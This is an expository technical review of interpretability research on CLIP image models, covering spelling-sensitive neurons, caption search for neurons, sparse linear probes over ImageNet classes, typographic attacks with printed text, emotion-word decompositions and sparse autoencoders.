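The nearest neighbours of "France" in this embedding include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". "Lightbox" is a near neighbour of "xbox". Some neurons in the layer respond to spelling. One responds to words ending in "-ing", and its activation roughly follows the number of letters that would have to change to give a word that ending. Sums such as "King" − "Man" + "Woman" = "Queen" worked in some cases, but only after the researchers removed these spelling neurons.

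In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) measured the mixture in a more controlled version of the embedding. They drew 1,561 words and invented words on 96 photographs, in varied fonts and positions. For each picture, they took the network's output and subtracted its output for the same picture with the letters scrambled. They averaged these differences over the photographs to get one embedding per word, then subtracted the average over the vocabulary. The table shows how often a word's partner was among its ten nearest neighbours. CLIP-B is a CLIP vision transformer, DINOv3-7B learned from images without captions, and Qwen3-8B is a text model that received the words as text.

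| Partner | CLIP-B | Untrained transformer | DINOv3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 55% | 2% | 60% | 97% |
| Synonym | 20% | 1% | 10% | 74% |
| Word one letter away | 85% | 33% | 62% | 24% |
| Plural, or word without its negative prefix | 99% | 5% | 85% | 87% |

CLIP-B clearly encodes some meaning, since it links "germany" with "berlin", which look nothing alike. But it finds a word one letter away about four times as often as a synonym. Its nearest neighbours for "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch". A third of the one-letter pairs can be found without any training, because the pictures of the two words share most of their pixels. The DINOv3 column suggests that a network can learn such relations from images alone, although it may have learned some of them from writing in those images.

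CLIP can also recognize the spelling of strings that have no meaning. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) made pictures of 20,000 random letter strings and tested whether a CLIP transformer could match each picture to its text. It matched 62% correctly, compared with 76% for real words. They also matched photographs to pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, using only the image network. Accuracy was 10.6%, about a hundred times the chance rate but far below the 56.7% the same model reached with its text network.

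Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, found less overlap between written words and pictures. When they printed words over photographs, the words did not shift CLIP's representation of the image according to the category they named. They concluded that CLIP represents written words differently from pictures of things. The two results can both be true if a written name and a picture activate some of the same neurons and many different ones.

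The results of such tests also depend on the depth of the layer. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained classifiers on a network's activations for photographs and tested them on its activations for pictures of the class names, then did the reverse. In a large CLIP transformer, the classifiers began to transfer only in about the last tenth of the network, well after it could recognize objects and words separately. A photograph of a horse was noticeably closer to the word "horse" than to "house" only in the deepest layers. If ResNets behave similarly, Goh and colleagues tested neurons at the right depth, and the same tests on earlier layers would have found mostly responses to spelling.

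Goh and colleagues found no neuron that responded to the meaning of words in non-Latin scripts. CLIP recognizes Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing and activates the neurons for those regions, but it apparently extracts little from a word in these scripts beyond where the writing comes from. The team had filtered the training data to English, but enough text in other European languages, and some in Indonesian, evidently remained for CLIP to learn a few words.

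### From a neuron to a caption

The second method needs a formula that connects one neuron in the image network to the output of the text network. As described earlier, the image vector is a sum over neurons n, attention heads h and grid positions i, in which the attention weights $a_i^h$ of each head add up to 1. Suppose that all positions are alike, so that neuron n has the same value $z^n$ everywhere. Then

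$$M(I) = \sum_n \sum_h z^n\, w^{n,h} \sum_i a_i^h = \sum_n z^n \Big(\sum_h w^{n,h}\Big).$$

The attention weights were the only nonlinear part of this step, and they have dropped out. What remains is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant, and each neuron now has a single direction, the sum of its vectors over all heads. CLIP scores a caption by multiplying the image vector with the caption's vector $x_{\text{text}}$. With the neurons' values collected in a list $x_{\text{img}}$ and their directions in the rows of a matrix W, the score, or logit, becomes

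$$\text{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\;\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}.$$

Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme" and focus on the numerator. The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either the image or the text when the other is fixed.

Fixing the text gives a list of weights, $W x_{\text{text}}$, with one number per neuron. CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody trained it on because a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" supplies the weights for a new classifier. Fixing the image side to a single neuron gives a score for any caption. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so Goh used hill climbing, which repeatedly changes the text and keeps the changes that raise the score.

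The search produced strings such as "love a smile like this !rohmatyrevolt" for a happiness neuron and "omg! ftheshockedcofphie" for a neuron that responds to shock. The readable parts fit what the pictures suggest. But the researchers picked the published strings by hand from a set of 28, so the examples don't show how often the search gives a sensible answer.

The nonsense at the end of these strings may mean that the search exploits quirks of the text network. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes a later search that uses gradients to find text matching a given image. Longer texts always scored better on the CLIP model that guided the search, but they did not necessarily produce better pictures when given to an image generator. The highest-scoring text may therefore not be the best description.

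### How good the shortcut is

Goh and colleagues checked their formula on a set of emotion words. For each word, they took the neuron with the largest weight, raised its activation while the network processed a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score increased. This shows that the weights have the right sign for those neurons. However, the formula should work best on a blank image, because its positions are nearly alike.

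In real photographs the positions differ, and the heads don't weight them equally. Bu and Gandelsman found that attention pooling in a CLIP ResNet always concentrates heavily on the last position. They also found a set of fewer than 18 neurons that change the strength of this concentration. These neurons affect the output both by adding their own vectors and by redirecting attention, which the formula leaves out.

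Their accuracy test, described earlier, shows roughly how much accuracy CLIP loses when each neuron is assigned one direction. The table also includes a larger model and approximations with two or three directions. CLIP classified the ImageNet photographs zero-shot, from the class names alone.

| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
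| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| One direction per neuron and head | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The result in the last row is almost mathematically guaranteed, because a neuron's contribution through one head is always a multiple of the same vector $w^{n,h}$, whatever the attention weights. The loss with one direction per neuron is more informative, because the 2021 formula also gives each neuron only one direction. This loss means that the heads spread a neuron's effect over several directions, in proportions that change from image to image.

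This does not directly test the 2021 formula. Bu and Gandelsman fitted each direction to the neuron's largest contributions on real images and kept the true size of its contribution in each photograph. The 2021 formula adds up the vectors of all heads with equal weight and ignores attention, so it would probably lose more. Bu and Gandelsman also used larger models than RN50x4. However, a direction too crude to reproduce a classifier's decisions can still point to the right caption.

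The words that best describe a neuron don't always match its top images. Bu and Gandelsman described directions as weighted sums of common words. For a neuron whose top images show routers, the leading words were "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". When they looked at the same neuron through a single attention head, the first word was "routers". Splitting by head made less difference for their butterfly neuron, because "wings" and "butterfly" were at the top of its list before the split.

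The denominator hides a further approximation. CLIP divides by the length of the whole image vector, which changes when any neuron changes. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, worked out the effect for components of CLIP transformers. Leaving aside a normalization step that those models add, if a component with activation $a_j$ adds $a_j v_j$ to the image vector x, and y is the current cosine similarity with a caption whose vector t has length one, its contribution is approximately

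$$\frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(v_j\cdot t \;-\; y\,\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

The caption search uses only the first term in the brackets, without the activation. The second term lowers the contribution of a component that points in the same direction as the image vector. In an image full of smiles, another smile neuron therefore adds less to the match with "happy" than you would expect from its fixed score.

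Dreyer and colleagues removed components from CLIP in order of estimated importance and measured the average score that remained, where a lower average means a better ranking. Ranking components by a fixed score, like the one used in the caption search, gave an average of 20.0, compared with about 25 for a random order. Multiplying the fixed score by the component's activation lowered the average to between 16.6 and 17.5. A fixed score is therefore informative about a component, but it doesn't measure how much the component matters in a particular image.

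### Sets of words for neurons in transformers

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, extended the idea to CLIP's vision transformers. Neurons there sit inside the network's blocks, and their direct contribution to the output is negligible. Switching them off isn't very informative either, because other neurons compensate. The researchers therefore followed each neuron's signal through the attention heads of all later layers and from there straight to the output:

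$$\phi_n^{l}(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big).$$

The first bracket is the activation p of neuron n in layer l at position i, times a later head's attention to that position. The second bracket, which doesn't depend on the image, is the vector $w^{l,n}$ that the neuron writes, multiplied by the head's matrix $W_{VO}$ and projected into CLIP's output space with P. For each neuron, this "second-order effect" was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Unlike in the ResNets, one direction per neuron reproduced the effect with negligible loss of accuracy.

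An algorithm turns a direction into words by approximating it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, chosen from those of 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions. With 128 texts per neuron, classification accuracy came close to the original. One neuron's leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images included cars and boats.

Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that the neurons are polysemantic, whereas Goh and colleagues had judged most of the 50 neurons they sampled to be interpretable. The two groups studied different architectures and layers, so they may both be right. The method also matters because a list of 128 texts can include meanings that a search for the single best caption would miss.

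The group then tested whether the words could predict CLIP's behaviour. For a pair of classes, they took words from the neurons that matter most for telling the two apart, and had an image generator draw one class together with things the words named. Of 100 such pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs, the figure was between 5 and 8. Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP, but the words did predict some of its mistakes. Like the 2021 formula, the method ignores any effect a neuron has on the attention patterns of later heads.

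## Writing ImageNet classes as sums of a few neurons

The caption search connects one neuron at a time to CLIP's output, but CLIP recognizes most things through combinations of neurons. To see how neurons combine, Goh and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's activations and restricted it to a few neurons for each ImageNet class. A person can then read each class as a short weighted sum of neurons and check whether the terms make sense.

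### Three neurons per class

The classifier is a linear probe, like the one that defines a theme in faceted visualization. The researcher runs labelled photographs through CLIP without changing its weights and records the activation $a_n(x)$ of each neuron n on each photograph x. Every class c gets a score,

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{n=1}^{2560} W_{cn}\,a_n(x),$$

and the probe chooses the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights W and the constants b. With 1,000 classes and 2,560 neurons there are 2.56 million weights, far too many to look through. The sparse probe used three neurons per class on average. That leaves about 3,000 weights, or 0.12% of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

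The standard way to produce so many zeros is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p_{c_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{c,n}|W_{cn}|.$$

Here $p_{c_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of photograph i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight costs λ per unit of size, even when it is tiny, so it has to earn its place. At the end of training, $W_{cn}$ can be zero only if

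$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(y_{ic}-p_c(x_i)\big)\,a_n(x_i)\right| \le \lambda,$$

where $y_{ic}$ is 1 if photograph i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. The difference $y_{ic}-p_c(x_i)$ is the error that remains after the other neurons have done their work. A neuron therefore enters the sum only if its activation tracks that remaining error closely enough.

The more common L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights. It shrinks the weights but does not remove them, because the square of a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. The table shows both effects on three invented weights, for a loss of ½(w − ŵ)², where ŵ is the best weight without a penalty. The L1 penalty is λ|w| and the L2 penalty is ½λw², with λ = 0.5.

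| No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.20 |

Goh and colleagues write that they followed the method of Radford and colleagues, but that method uses an L2 penalty. They must have changed it to get a sparse probe, but do not explain how. An L1 penalty is the most likely choice, though they could also have kept only the largest weights and retrained.

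The sparse probe ranked the correct class in its top five for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Radford and colleagues' full probe on RN50x4 ranked the correct class first for 78.2% of images. The sparse probe's top-1 accuracy can't exceed its top-5 accuracy, so it is at least 21.8 points lower than the full probe's.

The top-5 measure also favours a probe built from broad concepts. Suppose ten classes are birds and the probe uses only a bird neuron, with the same weight for all ten. It couldn't distinguish an eagle from a robin, but for a bird image the correct class would be in its top five half the time and ranked first one time in ten. Finer distinctions probably depend on many of the weights that the penalty removed.

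The sparse probe is a new classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Its weights show that a few neurons carry much of the information needed to recognize a class, but not that CLIP relies on those neurons when it classifies images without the probe, using weights from its text network.

### How finance can make a piggy bank

OpenAI identified neuron 1330 as a finance neuron. It responds to pictures of piggy banks, but banknotes and price lists also have to do with money, so a probe needs more than this neuron to single out piggy banks. Suppose the probe adds a neuron for toys and gives both neurons a weight of 2. The toy neuron and the weights are invented for this example.

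| Picture | Finance | Toys | Score for "piggy bank" | Score for the dog's breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piggy bank | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Teddy bear | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog with dollar signs | 6 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

The sum works in the first three rows because a piggy bank excites both neurons moderately and so scores higher than a picture that excites only one. But a picture can also score high without exciting both. In the last row, the finance neuron is active enough to make up for the missing toy, and the probe classifies the dog as a piggy bank.

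### Writing on the picture

The finance neuron also responds to a row of three dollar signs and to words such as "price" and "cheap". If it contributes to the piggy bank class, writing dollar signs on an unrelated photograph should make the model more likely to classify it as "piggy bank". This is a stronger test than looking at the neuron's top images again, because it changes the input and checks for a specific predicted mistake.

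Goh and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They printed the text in one font at the same eight positions in every image, and counted an attack as successful if the target became the most likely class. They did not count images that already had the target as their top class.

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
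| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found the "trash", "meow" and dollar-sign attacks by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. They found "shark" by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks. The neuron-based attacks are therefore better evidence for the team's interpretations of the neurons, although the article does not report how many attacks chosen this way failed.

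These success rates are for linear probes, which are trained on photographs labeled with numbers rather than class names. For the word "trash" to make a probe output the number for "waste container", it must excite some of the same neurons as the photographs in that class. This could happen because CLIP has a neuron for the concept, or because some of the photographs show bins with "trash" written on them, in which case the probe could have learned to use neurons that respond only to the word.

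The attack also doesn't isolate a single neuron. Dollar signs presumably excite neurons other than 1330, the finance neuron, and any of them might contribute to the result. A more direct test, which the article doesn't report, would hold the finance neuron at its normal value while the dollar signs are in the picture and check whether the attack still works. The article also gives no success rate for unrelated text of the same size, which would show how much of the attack's success comes from covering part of the image.

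The attacked classifier labeled 74.2% of images correctly before the attack, while the sparse probe's first choice can't have been right more than 56.4% of the time. The attacks therefore show that the link between dollar signs and piggy banks exists outside the three-neuron model. The attacked classifier may not have been Radford and colleagues' probe either, because if the 74.2% comes from the same 1,000 images, it is about three standard errors below their 78.2%.

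CLIP's zero-shot classifier has the same weakness. Chelsea Voss, who led this part of the work, found that handwritten labels on real objects could fool it. The team also gave it a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of letters that spell a different colour. The mismatch slows people down, and it led CLIP to make many errors.

### Birds, dogs and water

Many classes in the sparse probe share neurons. A bird neuron contributes to classes including bald eagle, kite, magpie, albatross and stork. A dog neuron contributes to classes such as Siberian husky and border collie, and a neuron for string instruments contributes to guitars, violin, cello and banjo. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so that a Labrador retriever is a canine, a mammal and an animal. The shared neurons roughly match the upper levels of this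 hierarchy. CLIP was not trained on the hierarchy, and Goh and colleagues suggest that such structure "may be a universal feature of learning systems".

The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. CLIP had no access to WordNet, but it learned from captions in which people call eagles "birds" and huskies "dogs", so it could have learned the categories from human language. A better test would be to train the same sparse probe on networks that learned without captions, and check whether classes that are close in WordNet share neurons more often than chance would predict. The article gives examples of groups but no such measurement.

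Some of the groups also look more like associations than categories. The string instrument neuron supports "plectrum", a pick for playing a guitar, not an instrument. Another neuron connects water-related classes, a grouping the team calls unconventional. Things that often appear together in pictures or captions would produce both patterns without any hierarchy.

The team saw hints of the same structure among the region neurons, which cover areas as large as the whole world and the northern hemisphere and as small as the United States and its West Coast. But these neurons don't consistently behave like levels of a hierarchy. The Europe neuron responds to the names of European cities, while the United States neuron generally doesn't respond to the names of American cities, which instead activate neurons such as the one for the West Coast. The set of regions also varies between models. Every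 CLIP model the team examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no United Kingdom neuron and seem to represent the country as part of Europe.

### Emotion words as sums

English has many more emotion words than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP represents emotions without a neuron of their own, Goh and colleagues applied a similar method to text. They took emotion words from a published "feeling wheel" and put each into three captions, such as "i am feeling {emotion}". The bilinear formula turns each caption into a list of weights, one per image neuron. They then used sparse logistic regression to find the few neurons whose weights best distinguish one emotion word from the others.

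| Word | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

The regression selects neurons that distinguish one emotion word from the others, so a neuron linked equally to all emotion words, perhaps one for faces, would drop out. "Success + grumpy" therefore describes how "jealous" differs from other emotion words, and may not include everything CLIP associates with jealousy. With only three captions per word and 2,560 neurons to select from, quite different sets of neurons could probably separate the words equally well.

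The researchers then manually removed neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words ("bigrams"). This makes the sums easier to read, but also more purely conceptual in appearance than the regression's output.

The blank-image check described earlier tests only part of each sum. The team raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight and confirmed that the emotion word's score increased. For "jealous", this supports one of the two terms but does not test whether they work together. For "intimate", it leaves the negative weight on sickness untested unless that weight was the largest. Goh and colleagues point out that subtracting sickness would exclude intimate moments with a loved one who is ill.

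Other sums contain associations that could matter when CLIP is used. The sum for "accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. A neuron for mental illness contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". The team thinks several of these links are probably spurious correlations, which CLIP may have learned from how people caption pictures.

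The team also summarized the complete lists of weights, so that the result would not depend on which neurons a sparse regression picked. It used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates many lists as sums of a few shared patterns. Two patterns roughly matched the axes psychologists often use, pleasantness and arousal. Seven came close to a familiar set of basic emotions, with affection in place of disgust. But all the lists come from captions, so the text network alone could have supplied the structure by learning how people use emotion words.

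### What a short sum leaves out

A sparsity penalty selects among neurons that carry similar information. Suppose neuron B's activation is always 0.9 times neuron A's, and a class needs a contribution of twice A's activation. A weight of 2 on A provides this with an L1 penalty of 2λ, while B would need a weight of 2.22 and incur a penalty of 2.22λ. L1 regularization therefore puts all the weight on A and none on B, whereas an L2 penalty would give A a weight of about 1.1 and B about 1.0. With L1, B looks irrelevant to the class although it is nearly as informative as A, and a slight change in the training images could reverse their roles.

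The neuron labels are also simplifications. The waste container neuron behind the "trash" attack also responds to necklaces, but someone who reads "waste" in a class's sum would not expect jewellery to raise the class's score.

CLIP can often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks, but the team found no neuron for the city and could not break it down into meaningful parts such as "California" and "city". OpenAI suggested that CLIP might represent San Francisco as a direction (a particular pattern across many neurons) or in some more complex form. CLIP's features also contain some information about location more generally. A full linear probe that Radford and colleagues trained on RN50x4 picked the correct country out of 211 for 30.3% of photographs.

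### Directions instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders, introduced earlier, look for such directions instead of selecting from existing neurons. Each of their features, or components, has its own direction $v_j$, and an activation vector x becomes

$$x = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of component j and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A direction can combine many neurons, so San Francisco could in principle have a component of its own even though it has no neuron.

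Dreyer and colleagues trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on the last layer of several CLIP transformers, allowing 64 to be active per image. They automatically labelled each component with the class name from ImageNet's larger list that best fitted the images that activated it most. This gave 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. The autoencoder's labels were also more varied than those of the network's own neurons. Part of this advantage comes from the autoencoder's size, since 30,000 components have many more chances to match a new label. Some components fitted none of the names well and seemed to represent things such as clip art, video game graphics or US states.

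Most of the 17,455 components that were active often enough to study in one large model were not easy to interpret. They scored low on "clarity", which measures how alike a component's top images look. Strongly active components tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). The automatic labels are also imperfect, because they come from another CLIP-type model that may share the studied model's errors.

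Researchers also need to know how interpretable an autoencoder would look if it had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with randomly initialized ones, including on CLIP's ViT-B/32. For components active on fewer than 0.1% of images, it shows images from four levels of activation, not just the highest. If a random component's images also seem to share a theme, a shared theme in a trained component's images is weak evidence that training found a real concept. The same comparison would be useful for neurons. Goh and colleagues reported, from qualitative experience, that CLIP's neurons seemed easier to interpret than random directions.

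*Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a "Contextual Dependency Score" for components in several CLIP models, to complement descriptions of what those components represent. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses autoencoders while retraining CLIP itself for a classification task. It keeps a linear classifier on top, as in a probe, but constrains how the image representations may change.

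### What linear classifiers pick up

A probe for classes, like the probes that define themes, can pick up features of its training photographs that are unrelated to the subject. Dreyer and colleagues compared this risk with that of text prompts. They looked for photographs that CLIP matched strongly with the wrong class name, and flagged components that contributed far more than they usually do for that class. They inspected the flagged components and listed 76 cases of ambiguous words (such as "crane", the bird or the machine), 78 of compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), 21 of writing in the picture and 57 of spurious visual cues.

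They then tested how well each kind of classifier could tell real members of a class from these misleading images. Linear classifiers did better than text prompts on ambiguous words, compound nouns and writing, but worse on spurious cues. The first result is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers found these cases by looking for mistakes made with text prompts. The test of spurious cues may favor text prompts, since it includes 50 known quirks of ImageNet, which a classifier trained on ImageNet is especially likely to have learned. Longer class descriptions made text prompts noticeably better with ambiguous words but made no difference to spurious cues.

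Such a cue can strongly affect a medical classifier. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the image vectors of a CLIP model adapted to skin photographs. Two of the most influential autoencoder components responded to red or pink colouring in the background. When the researchers made the images redder, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other images. It had learned to treat redness as evidence against melanoma.

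They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the image vectors along the direction for redness, so that redness no longer predicted the answer. After retraining, redder images lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of 21.
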